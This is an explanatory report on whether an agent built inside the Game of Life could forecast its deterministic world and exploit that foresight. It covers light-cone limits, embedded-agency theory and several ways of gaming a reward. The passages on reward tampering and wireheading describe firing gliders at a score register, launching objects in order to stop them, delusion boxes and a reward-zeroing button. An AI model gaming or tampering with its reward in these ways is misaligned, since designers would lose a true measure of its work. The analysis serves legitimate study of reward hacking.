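# Can an agent inside a deterministic world predict that world and game its own score?

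## Deterministic worlds and agents made of the same parts

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state together, step by step. Every cell follows the same fixed rule, which depends only on the cell's own state and the states of its neighbours. The best-known example is the Game of Life (Life), which the mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner (1970) popularised in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Life is deterministic, so the rule and the starting state fix every later state of the grid, including the behaviour of any machine that the cells form.

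Suppose a designer builds such a machine, a large pattern of cells, and gives it one point for every moving object it stops on the way to a protected patch of the grid. The designer wants the score to measure protection, but the pattern could also earn points by launching objects itself and then stopping them. If some cells on the grid hold the running total, it could fire something at those cells to change the number. Both tricks game the score, which means they get a high score without doing what the designer meant it to measure. The second is also tampering, which covers any change to the score's stored value, its inputs or the process that computes it. Both tricks work far better with foresight, because the pattern has to place its shots where they will have the right effect many steps later. Could a pattern inside the grid predict what will happen and use that prediction to game its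 score?

### The rule, and what it can build

Each cell in Life is either live or dead, and its neighbours are the eight cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. A live cell stays live at the next step if two or three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live, and otherwise stays dead. All cells change at the same moment, on a grid without edges.

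Three live cells in a horizontal row form a pattern that Conway called a blinker. The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. The row is now vertical, and one step later the same rules make it horizontal again.

The glider needs five live cells. Here it is over four steps, with # for a live cell:

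```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell further down and one to the right. A cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no influence can travel faster than one cell per step, a limit Conway named the speed of light. A glider travels at a quarter of that speed. Other moving patterns, called spaceships, travel horizontally or vertically at half of it.

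Even when the rules are simple, the outcome can be hard to predict. Conway followed one five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, for 460 steps without learning its fate. Gardner later reported that it settles down after 1,103 steps, by which time it has sent out six gliders and left behind small stable and blinking objects. A seven-cell pattern, the acorn, takes 5,206 steps to settle.

Gliders and spaceships can also be used to compute. A team at MIT that included William Gosper found a "gun" that emits a new glider every 30 steps. A regular stream like this can carry a message, with a ship standing for 1 and a gap for 0. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, explain how collisions between ships can produce logic gates. Two streams, *a* and *b*, can be made to cross so that ships that meet destroy each other. A ship from *a* then gets through only where *b* has a gap, so the outgoing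 stream is "*a* and not *b*". If *a* is an unbroken stream from a gun, the output is "not *b*". If "not *b*" then crosses a fresh copy of the original *a*, the output is "*a* and *b*". A builder can assemble any logic circuit from these gates, although timing the streams takes a good deal of engineering.

Gosper and Conway independently showed that gliders can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Life can therefore run any program, given enough room and steps. It can also simulate any cellular automaton, as Salo and Törmä note in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (2023), including Life itself. Myreen and Carneiro built a circuit that simulates Life within Life and proved it correct with a proof-checking program. Their construction represents each simulated cell by a block of 3,150 by 3,150 real cells and needs 35,160 real steps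 for each simulated step. An older design by Brice Due, which Ghassaei explains piece by piece, uses blocks of 2,058 by 2,058 cells and 35,328 steps. A pattern can therefore contain a working model of part of its own world, but in both designs the model runs tens of thousands of times slower than the world around it.

Because Life can run any program, it can run an agent, meaning a program that takes in signals, keeps a memory and selects actions. Conway thought a large enough random grid would probably produce intelligent, self-reproducing animals after a long time, though Gardner preferred the word "possible". *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Life as an existence proof that worlds can contain agents, without suggesting that anyone should program one there. This report uses Life for the same purpose because its rules fit in a paragraph and leave no room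 for hidden randomness.

### Predicting from outside and from inside

The classic picture of a fully predictable world comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities* (1814). Laplace regarded the present state of the universe as the effect of its previous state and the cause of its next. He imagined an intellect that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past.

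Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, put the idea into a formula. A universe is deterministic if a law-like function *f* takes its state at any starting time to exactly one state at each later time:

*U*ₜ = *f*(*U*₀)

In Life, *f* amounts to applying the rule *t* times. In Laplace's picture the present fixes both the future and the past, but in Life it fixes only the future. A lone live cell and a lone pair of live cells both die at the next step, so an observer who finds an empty grid cannot tell which of them was there before. Only the forward direction matters to an agent that wants to know what is coming.

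Laplace's intellect could calculate from outside the world or from inside it. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish these two cases, which earlier discussions often conflated. An external predictor stands outside the world and does not affect it, so if it knows the starting state and the rule, it can in principle foresee everything. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its memory takes up cells, its calculations take up steps, and its forecasts are events on the grid.

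A person running Life on a computer can predict the grid's future far more easily than anything on the grid can. *Reality and super-reality* (2021) describes a hypothetical computer built in Life that sends out probes and assembles an internal map of its surroundings. If the player pauses the program and resumes it a day later, the interruption leaves no trace on the grid. During the pause, the player could copy the grid and run the copy a million steps ahead to see what will happen. The computer on the grid has no such pause, because its world advances while it computes.

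So determinism alone guarantees a forecast only to a predictor outside the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* holds that an intelligence inside the world cannot have the computing power that Laplace's intellect would need. Rummens and Cuypers argue that even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because a predictor inside the world can meet a system that reads the forecast and does the opposite.

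These strong conclusions apply to a very demanding standard. Rummens and Cuypers define embedded predictability as requiring some part of the universe to predict *all* future events, but to cheat, a pattern needs to predict only the few that affect its score. Laplace thought the human mind would remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he imagined, but he also described how well people had predicted the return of a comet. Halley announced that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and Clairaut calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn to narrow down the date. Both men were embedded predictors. They succeeded with a tiny share of the facts about the universe because the comet's motion was largely regular and the comet could not respond to the forecast. A glider crossing empty space is just as easy to predict.

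### Choosing in a world with one future

A pattern can choose between moves even though the rule already determines which one it will take. Suppose it compares the expected scores of firing a gun and holding fire, then takes the move with the higher score. Streams of gliders pass through gates that compare the two numbers, and the result opens or blocks the gun. The choice is that computation, and the world carries it out by applying its rule. If the other move had scored higher, the pattern would have taken it instead.

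Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Physics* (2008) traces the confusion about determinism and control to a mental picture in which "Me" and "Physics" compete to determine the future, so that whatever physics determines is outside the person's control. Its companion piece, *Timeless Control*, argues that a person is within physics, so physics also controls anything the person controls. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point in an interview with *Reason* magazine, where he called fatalism "determinism with you left out".

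Dennett also built an argument on Life, which Steward (2006) reconstructs and criticises in *Determinism and Inevitability*. Some Life patterns survive by moving away from, deflecting or consuming whatever would destroy them. Deterministic worlds therefore contain avoiders, and some things in them are avoided, so Dennett concluded that not everything in them is inevitable. One objection is that nothing that was really going to happen is ever avoided. Dennett replied with the example of a baseball player who ducks a ball. The ball was never going to hit the player, because its approach caused the player to duck.

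Steward thinks this argument shows less than Dennett hoped. Only what actually happens can be inevitable, so someone who thinks determinism makes everything inevitable can grant that harms that never happened were not inevitable. A better version says that the avoided harm could have happened, in the sense that it does happen in worlds that start out slightly different. Steward thinks this supports, at best, a heavily qualified form of the conclusion.

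The qualified form is enough for judging a score. A designer can run the grid once with the pattern intact and once with a few cells changed so that the gun never fires, then compare the totals. If they differ, the pattern's computation affected its score, and gaming requires no more control than that. Judging the score doesn't require deciding whether this control also amounts to free will.

### What changes when the agent is inside

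*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems with applying theories of rational action to agents of this kind. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about his own brain. Most formal theory describes agents like Alexei. Its most ambitious model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, but AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of those environments.

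An embedded agent is an agent made of the same parts as its world, and the world's rule determines its behaviour. It has no guaranteed channels for input and output. A designer may intend certain cells to be the agent's sensors, but a stray glider can hit its memory directly, and the agent can affect the world through debris that nobody counted as an action. Clean channels can exist as a special case, though in Life someone has to build and defend the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can reach the agent's internal state only through its input cells, the ordinary model of an agent and a separate environment applies again.

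The world is also larger than the agent, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that Emmy cannot store an accurate, detailed model of everything around her. This undermines the usual method of listing possible worlds and striking out those that the evidence contradicts, because the true world is not on her list. An agent may still be able to model a mostly empty grid, which has a short description, but in a crowded grid it has to leave out details that may matter.

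Finally, the agent has to reason about itself, since its own future actions are part of what it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with a simple example. An agent can take either five dollars or ten, and it keeps what it takes. It searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking five pays more than taking ten, it takes five. Otherwise, it takes ten.

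If the agent could prove the statement "if the agent takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing", it would take five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if the agent can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five dollars, and more thinking does not correct the error. An agent that estimates probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of any outcome given that it does is zero divided by zero.

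More recent work builds in self-prediction from the start. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations and hold beliefs about whole universes that contain them. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a joint model in which agent and environment form one process with no outside input, as a pattern in Life and its surroundings do.

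Whether such a pattern could cheat depends on several checks, taken in order because a pattern that fails an early one has no forecast to exploit. First, it must learn enough about the present state of the grid from signals that travel at most one cell per step. Second, it must compute the event that interests it before that event happens, using hardware that runs no faster than the world allows. Third, the question must be one it can get right, since even with ample knowledge and time it must get some questions wrong, including some about itself. Fourth, it must use the forecast to gain points it does not deserve, in a world that may react. Finally, its success depends on the designer, who chooses what the score counts, where it is kept and what on the grid can reach it.

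## Stating the world, the agent and the score

Before running any of these checks, the designer has to specify exactly what the world is, which part of it is the agent, and what earns points. The rule and the starting state define the world. Defining the agent and the score is harder, because nothing on the grid marks a cell as part of an agent, and the rule doesn't include points. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives a general way to state such a problem. It starts from the usual theory, in which the agent is separate from its world, and moves the agent inside in two stages.

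### Moving the agent into the world

A separate agent and its world take turns. The agent outputs an action, the world returns an observation, and the agent picks its next action in light of everything that has happened so far. A companion paper, Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), defines the value of taking action *a* after history *h* in roughly this way:

*V*(*h*, *a*) = Σₒ ρ(*o* | *h*, *a*) · [γ · *u*(*hao*) + max *V*(*hao*, *a*′)]

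The sum runs over every observation *o* the agent might receive, and ρ is the probability the agent assigns to it. *u* gives the points for the history so far, and γ is the weight of the current step. The last term is the value of the best next action *a*′, so the agent assumes it will also choose well later.

This formula doesn't limit how long the agent may think. Orseau and Ring therefore draw on Stuart Russell's work on bounded optimality and give the agent a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per turn. If the agent doesn't finish in time, the world receives a default action instead. The world still cannot modify the agent.

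Their next version puts the agent's code and memory in the world. On each turn, the code proposes what code should run next, and the world returns the code that will actually run. The two differ if, for example, something has altered the memory in between. The agent can now die, and a world can give no reward to one particular agent's code. In principle, the agent can also predict changes to its own code, which AIXI cannot do. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the world can read and write the agent's memory directly. But the code still runs on an infinitely fast computer outside the world.

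The final version removes that computer, and the world's own rule computes the agent. The designer no longer needs to set a limit on thinking time, since the agent gets whatever computation the world carries out in its cells. The agent's proposal and the world's reply merge into a single event, and the formula becomes shorter. With *L* for the size limit, it reads:

π\* = the starting pattern π₁, of at most *L* bits, with the highest *V*(π₁)

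*V*(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · *u*(π₁…πₜ) + *V*(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over every possible πₜ. The symbols mean the following:

- π₁ is the pattern that the designer places in the world at the start. Each later πₜ is whatever occupies the part of the world that the score examines at step *t*.
- *L* is the maximum size of π₁. In Life, one cell holds one bit. Without a limit, the best pattern for an unknown world might be infinitely large.
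- ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that πₜ comes next, given everything up to then.
- *u*(π₁…πₜ) is the number of points, between 0 and 1, that the history earns at step *t*.
- γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The weights of all the steps add up to 1.
- *V* is the expected total of weighted points still to come.

If the designer knows every cell of a Life grid, exactly one successor has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. The sum then reduces to a single chain:

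*V*(π₁) = γ₂ · *u*(π₁π₂) + γ₃ · *u*(π₁π₂π₃) + …

If the designer knows the pattern but not its surroundings, ρ spreads probability over the surroundings the pattern might meet. These probabilities describe the designer's ignorance, since the rule itself involves no chance.

The formula for the separate agent takes a maximum over actions at every turn, while the final formula takes only one maximum, over starting patterns, before the run begins. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the process that writes the starting pattern, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice, though they add that the programmers are part of the world too. A pattern can still compare moves and act on the result, but in the final formula that comparison is part of what the world computes. This also avoids the puzzles about agents that reason about themselves, because a pattern that reasons badly about itself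 gets whatever score that reasoning leads to.

Because the formula is so general, it gives little help in finding a good pattern. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it captures all the problems of being embedded, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves concede that it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about. These criticisms don't matter much if the goal is only to define what a high score would be.

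### A heart to protect

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton such as Life. The designer fills a square of *L* cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits gives a square of 100 by 100. The cells around it, which may be infinite in number, can start in any state. Some critical part of the pattern is its "heart". The score is 1 for each step at which the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders arriving from outside can destroy the heart, so the pattern may have to detect and avoid them.

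A simple heart would be a block of two by two live cells. Each live cell has three live neighbours, so it survives, and no dead cell beside the block has more than two, so none is born. The block therefore lasts for ever if nothing disturbs it. Suppose the designer gives each of the first 1,000 steps after the start a weight of 1/1,000, and the surroundings are empty with probability 0.9 and otherwise contain a glider that destroys an undefended heart after 200 steps. A bare block then has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and a pattern with a defence that always works has a value of 1. The defence adds only 0.08, so a high score where gliders are rare is poor evidence of skill.

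The time limit also makes the problem finite, because in 1,000 steps only cells within 1,000 cells of the examined area can affect it. There are finitely many ways to fill those cells and finitely many starting patterns, so someone outside the grid with enough computing power could find the best pattern by trying every combination.

The starting square has a clear edge, but the rule applies in the same way on both sides of it. After one step, cells on each side of the edge have responded to cells on the other. The pattern may send out gliders, absorb debris or move away altogether, along with its heart. Orseau and Ring warn that πₜ is then best understood as the part of the world used to compute the score. The designer can make that part as large as the whole grid, even though π₁ must fit within *L* cells. The score could, for example, count every live cell in the world.

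This leaves unclear what the heart stands for. Suppose a glider wrecks the sensors, memory and guns but leaves the block intact. The score stays at its maximum, which is right if the designer only wanted to preserve the block, but wrong if the designer wanted the agent to survive, because the agent is dead. Orseau and Ring leave open what makes something the same agent over time, so the designer has to settle it when choosing *u*.

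The functions *u* and γ determine which starting pattern is best, but π\* doesn't have to represent either of them. For example, a defence that fires whenever a glider trips a sensor can keep the heart alive without counting steps or storing any goal. A pattern can therefore exploit a flaw in the score without having any model of the score. If the designer tries millions of patterns and keeps the highest scorer, the search will favour any pattern that happens to exploit the flaw, so an undeserved score can come from the designer's selection as well as from foresight inside the pattern.

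### Putting a boundary back

If the designer does want to treat the pattern as an agent with senses and actions, Lewandowski and colleagues show what that requires. They study universal-local environments, which can run any program and apply one local rule to every cell. The future of a patch over a given period depends only on the patch and a surrounding border, which is wider for longer periods. For a single cell in Life, the border is its eight neighbours for one step and the 24 nearest cells for two.

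The embedded automaton has internal cells, input cells and output cells. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state from the same information. Both functions only describe what the world's ordinary rule does to those cells over *k* steps of the grid. *k* may be large because a pattern may take many grid steps to complete one step of its own computation.

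Under these definitions, inputs are clean when the input cells are exactly the border that affects the internal cells over *k* steps. The ordinary model of an agent and a separate environment then applies again. The agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a complete state that changes by a fixed rule, but the agent sees only a small part of it.

The condition is stricter than it sounds. Over 30 steps in Life, the border is 30 cells thick on every side. If the designer counts all of it as input, a glider that destroys the agent's memory is formally an observation. Inputs that work more like eyes need a defended boundary. A boundary that protects the agent from the world still doesn't stop the agent from changing a score stored elsewhere on the grid.

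Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that every embedded automaton has a finite capacity. In Life, *n* internal cells have 2ⁿ possible states, so a hundred cells have about 10³⁰. If the inputs stop changing, the automaton must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ of its own steps and then repeat itself for ever. It therefore cannot produce some sequences of behaviour, however its designer arranges the cells. The agent also has a minimum size, so it cannot sense or act on arbitrarily small parts of the world.

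These limits disappear if the agent acts on the grid but isn't made of its cells. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) put agents on elementary cellular automata, which consist of a single row of two-state cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. In the experiments, the row had 21 cells joined in a ring. The agent occupied one cell and saw that cell and its two neighbours. It could stay or move one cell left or right, and it could keep, flip or set the contents of its cell. The rule then updated the row. The reward was a weighted count of nearby 1s, with a weight of a quarter for each adjacent cell, halving with each step further out.

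Hernández-Orallo ran 2,000 policies for 300 steps each to study what makes an environment difficult. Most were short random programs in a small, purpose-built language. The programs were stored outside the ring of cells, so the rule could not damage them, and the automaton did not update while they ran. The ring's state alone no longer determined its next state, because each step also depended on an action from outside. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark for learning agents, has the same structure. The agent flips one bit of a row, and then a hidden rule updates the whole row. Such experiments can show whether an agent can learn or exploit a rule, but not whether a pattern made of cells could do the same calculation, because their agents' memory uses none of the world's cells and their computation uses none of its time steps.

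### Where the score lives

The formula lets the designer choose any score *u*. What an agent would have to do to game that score depends on where it is stored and what inputs it is computed from.

The heart score is a function of the history, computed outside the world. No cell stores the total, so the pattern has nothing to overwrite. It can change the score only by changing what happens in the window, which is also the only way to earn points honestly. Gaming the score means meeting its wording but not its purpose, as the surviving block does when the designer wanted a surviving agent. This defence works only if the outside scorer reads the true history. Orseau and Ring's paper on memory describes a world that lets an agent's record grow for a while, cuts off the latest part, alters the last remaining observation and lets the record grow again. The agent can check whether it would have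 taken the actions in its record, but in this world it always would have, so the check doesn't reveal the change. A scorer that relied on the agent's own record would be just as easy to fool.

The designer could instead keep the total **in a register**, meaning cells on the grid that a counting circuit updates. The agent could still game the score in all the earlier ways, but it could also tamper with the register. A well-aimed glider could change the number, break the circuit or trip the sensor that feeds it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes a reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. The paper mentions a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. In principle, a capable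 agent could use this bug to set the score directly.

Metoyer (2026) built a small example of a tamperable register in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. An agent in a grid world had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, it earned points for reducing three stored "needs", each starting at 0.5. The points for each step equaled the fall in the sum of the squared needs. The agent could keep earning points by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, because this relieved one of the needs. In some runs, it could also press a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing the button at the start earned 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 points without advancing the task. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the button tampers with the reward's inputs, because it changes the stored needs but not the reward formula.

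A score can also reach the agent as **a signal**, as one part of what it observes. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this case with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses and changes observations in any way the agent likes. An agent that maximises its reward signal would set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. Let *p* be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that its world contains such a box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using it. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The first quantity is larger once

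*p* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one. At an expected reward of 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure. A higher expected reward without the box delays the switch, but as long as *r* is below 1, the agent will switch once it is confident enough that the box exists.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) formally distinguish honest from dishonest ways to affect a signal. A task action changes what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world, while a manipulating action changes the observation directly, whatever the state is. The distinction is clear when the measuring channel lies outside the world's state. On a Life grid, however, the channel is itself made of cells, so every action that affects it does so by changing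 the state of the world. To apply the distinction there, the designer has to specify in advance which cells are to be measured and which only carry the measurement.

Finally, the score can be **a measure of how well the agent predicts**, for example one point each time it correctly forecasts its next observation. Whether this score is kept outside the world, in a register or in a signal, it has the weaknesses of that location. The agent can also raise it by making its observations easier to predict. Ring and Orseau argue that a prediction-seeking agent would set the delusion box to produce a simple sequence and shut out the real world. A pattern in Life could do the same without a box by walling off its sensors and forecasting an empty cell forever. Every forecast would be correct, so the points would not be false, but they would not measure the pattern's ability to predict anything else.

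Scoring the agent on what it learns helps with this. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent scores higher when its observations rule out more of the worlds it thought possible. Observations it writes for itself rule out very little, so they argue that the ideal version of this agent would not keep using the box. Lewandowski and colleagues' score, interactivity, is likewise low for behaviour that is easy to predict because it is simple.

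### When a high score is just good planning

A glider 100 cells away along a diagonal needs 400 steps to arrive. If a pattern forecasts the glider's path and moves a barrier into place at step 390, it has used foresight to raise its score. This is planning, because the pattern has done what the designer wanted. The same forecasting circuit could also direct a glider at the register. Whether a high score is undeserved therefore depends on what the designer meant to measure, not on how much or how well the pattern forecasts.

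Both Everitt and colleagues and Africa and Ting handle this by writing down two rewards, the one the agent actually receives and the one the designer intended. The same can be done with scores on a grid. Alongside *u*, the designer writes a second function, *w*, which gives the points that each history deserves. Let *V*ᵤ be the total under *u* and *V*ᵥᵥ the total under *w*, for the same starting pattern and surroundings. The undeserved part of the score is then

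*V*ᵤ − *V*ᵥᵥ

The pattern in the opening example earns one point for every moving object it stops on the way to a protected patch. If it stops 10 objects that came from elsewhere and 90 that it launched itself, it scores 100 but deserves 10. The difference can also be negative. A pattern that destroys a distant glider gun protects the patch better than one that blocks the gun's gliders one by one, but it earns no points for the gliders the gun no longer fires. The score would therefore rank the better plan lower even if no pattern gamed it.

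The comparison also works for runs that mix honest and dishonest points. Metoyer computed the best possible behaviour on a small, simplified version of the key-and-door grid. The best agent pressed the button once or twice and then reached the goal. The presses added only 0.012 or 0.048 points to the best total possible without them, depending on how fast the needs grew. Calling the whole run gaming would be misleading, since the agent did the task and earned nearly all of its score that way.

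The designer has to fix *w* before the run, because afterwards it is too easy to label any surprising strategy as cheating. For example, a pattern might keep its heart safe by clearing every glider from the area in the first hundred steps. That is excellent planning if *w* rewards survival, but it avoids the test if the designer wanted to see how the pattern reacts to threats.

A large undeserved score doesn't prove that the pattern foresaw anything, either. In Metoyer's main experiments on the larger grid, a standard learning algorithm solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in only 2 of 80 with it. The agents with the button tampered with their score but still behaved almost at random, with no sign of a plan, although finishing the task would have given them more reward than any amount of button-pressing. The designer can test whether foresight produced a pattern's undeserved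 points by repeating the earlier two-run comparison with the forecasting circuit disabled instead of the gun.

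## Can the agent learn enough about the world's present state?

A forecasting circuit can use only facts that are already inside the pattern, either because the designer put them there at the start or because signals have brought them in since. Signals travel at most one cell per step, so information from distant cells arrives late. The pattern can also store only a limited amount, because it has far fewer cells than the world around it.

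### How far news can travel

A cell's state depends on a square of 3 by 3 starting cells at step 1 and 5 by 5 at step 2. Each further step adds one layer, so the state at step *T* depends on

(2*T* + 1)²

starting cells. These are the starting cells in its past light cone, which contains everything that can have influenced it.

Now put an observer at that cell and let it make its forecast earlier, at step *t*. By then, only starting cells up to *t* away can have influenced it. The number of cells that matter to the event but cannot yet have affected the observer is

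(2*T* + 1)² − (2*t* + 1)² = 4(*T* − *t*)(*T* + *t* + 1)

At step 99, the observer still lacks 201² − 199² = 800 of the cells it needs to predict step 100. These cells form the outer ring of the square. If it wants to make the prediction 50 steps ahead, at step 50, it lacks 30,200 of the 40,401 cells, or about three quarters.

Even the single outer ring can decide the outcome. Suppose the inner square of 199 by 199 cells starts out empty, and the top side of the ring is an unbroken row of 201 live cells. At step 1, every dead cell directly below the row that touches three live cells comes alive, forming a new leading row of 199 cells. The leading row moves down one cell and gets two cells shorter with each step, until at step 100 only the observer's cell is left in it. If any one of the 201 cells had started out dead, the observer's cell would still be dead at step 100. So an observer that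 can rule nothing out beyond its view can't be certain about the next step, even if it has seen only empty space so far.

Distant sensors don't get around this limit. A sensor *s* cells from the observer needs at least *s* steps to send a message, so a message that arrives at step *t* left no later than step *t* − *s*. By then, only cells within *t* − *s* of the sensor could have influenced the sensor, so the message contains no information from more than *t* cells away from the observer.

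*Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* makes the same point about worlds with laws like ours. The manipulation argument, which concludes that free will and determinism are incompatible, assumes that determinism makes perfect prediction possible. The paper objects that nobody can predict an event with certainty if the event depends on something outside the predictor's past light cone. Manchak proves a related theorem for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity: an observer may predict its own future only in a closed universe, roughly one that is finite but has no edge. Manchak also argues that prediction is essentially impossible in general relativity under a better definition. McCoy (2017) replies in *Prediction in General Relativity* that such arguments depend on an implausible account of prediction.

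An agent that wants to cheat doesn't need certainty. Halley and Clairaut couldn't rule out an unseen body that would deflect their comet, but their forecast was still useful. The agent can't have observed anything outside its past light cone, but it may have other grounds for expecting nothing dangerous there.

### What restores foresight

The designer may know the starting state and write it into the pattern, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for signals. If the agent knows every starting cell within *R* cells of some place, the rule fixes what happens there for the first *R* steps. The number of cells it must know grows quickly with *R*, and a forecast that reaches step 1,000 can require more than four million.

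The agent also knows how it is built. If it is a pattern of 101 by 101 cells, its middle cell has 50 of the agent's own cells on every side, so nothing outside can affect that cell during the first 50 steps. In a thicker agent, the middle cell is protected for longer. The region that nothing outside can have affected shrinks by one cell on each side at every step, which leaves a square of 61 by 61 cells after 20 steps.

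If the designer puts the score's register inside the pattern or right next to it, the register lies in the part of the world that the agent can predict best. The agent needs information about distant cells to stop gliders it didn't launch, but it mostly needs facts about nearby cells to cheat by firing at the register or by launching objects and then stopping them. Ignorance of distant cells therefore hinders honest protection more than cheating.

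Stable and repeating patterns also help. After one good observation of a block or a blinker, the agent can predict the pattern until something hits it. If a gun fires every 30 steps, the agent can forecast the whole stream once it has worked out the timing.

In mostly empty surroundings, the agent gains time because small objects can't travel at the speed of light. In *Spaceship Speed Limits in "B3" Life-Like Cellular Automata*, Johnston (2009) gives Conway's proof that no spaceship in Life moves faster than a quarter of a cell per step diagonally or half a cell per step along a row or column. Suppose all live cells lie on or behind a diagonal line. Let C be a cell on that line and D the cell diagonally in front of it. D can be alive after two steps only if C and the two cells that touch both C and D are alive after one step. Those two cells come alive only if each had three live neighbours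 on or behind the line at the start. But then C had at least four live neighbours at the start, so it is dead after one step, and D can't be alive after two. The live region therefore advances by at most one diagonal line every two steps. Moving one cell diagonally means crossing two such lines, which takes at least four steps.

The row of 201 cells doesn't break this limit, because any diagonal line with the whole row behind it already reaches the observer's cell at the start. Only a very wide object can cover a long distance at full speed, so an agent that expects only small objects beyond 100 empty cells has roughly 200 steps before anything arrives along a row, or 400 along a diagonal.

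### How much warning a sentinel gives

Suppose a sentinel stands 50 cells out on the diagonal along which a glider is approaching. When the glider passes, the sentinel sends a signal that travels at half a cell per step. The signal arrives after 100 steps and the glider after 200, so the agent has 100 steps to respond. In general, for a sentinel at distance *d*, a threat with speed *v* and a signal with speed *s*,

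warning time = *d* · (1/*v* − 1/*s*)

The time that the sentinel needs to detect the glider comes off this total.

In empty space, however, such a signal is impossible, because nothing there can outrun a glider along its own diagonal. A detour doesn't help. One spaceship would need 100 steps to cover 50 cells along the row, and a second would need another 100 to cover 50 along the column, so the warning would arrive no sooner than the glider. The designer therefore has to build a signal path in advance. *Conway’s Game of Life*, an online glossary of patterns, lists a wire that carries signals at two thirds of a cell per step. Laid along the diagonal, it would deliver the warning in 75 steps, 125 steps before the glider arrives. The wire consists of ordinary cells, though, so debris can break it.

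A slow threat that approaches along a row is easier to deal with. The same glossary describes a 25-cell spaceship, discovered by David Bell in 1992, that moves at a third of a cell per step. It takes 150 steps to cover 50 cells, while a lightweight spaceship sent as a messenger takes 100, so the agent gets 50 steps of warning without any wire. If the threat is also a lightweight spaceship, it arrives at the same time as the messenger, and the agent gets no warning.

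The alarm also shows only that something passed the sentinel. To forecast a hit, the agent must assume that nothing will deflect the glider over the last 50 cells. The sentinel covers only one path. A complete ring at that distance around a single cell contains 400 cells, and a glider can pass through a gap.

### Forecasting from three cells

*Predicting Cellular Automata* (Toole and Page, 2011) measured how well an agent can forecast after seeing only a small part of its world. Toole and Page used all 256 elementary cellular automata, the same one-row worlds as Hernández-Orallo. Each row was a ring of 20 cells that started in a random state. The agent saw the starting states of one cell and its two neighbours, and had to predict that cell's state 53 steps later. Toole and Page chose a prime number so that repeating patterns would not distort the results. Other intervals between 10 and 100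 steps gave similar results in almost all cases.

The agent didn't know the rule. For each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, it counted how often the middle cell ended up as 0 or 1 over 1,000 training runs, and then predicted the more common outcome. Toole and Page tested these predictions on 500 new random starts. They also tested small groups of agents that voted on the outcome. One group joined the original agent with two agents centred on the neighbouring cells, another joined it with two agents that watched randomly chosen cells, and the largest combined all five.

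They grouped the results by Stephen Wolfram's four classes of behaviour:

| Class | What the rule usually produces | One agent | Five agents voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The same uniform row | 99.8% | 99.7% |
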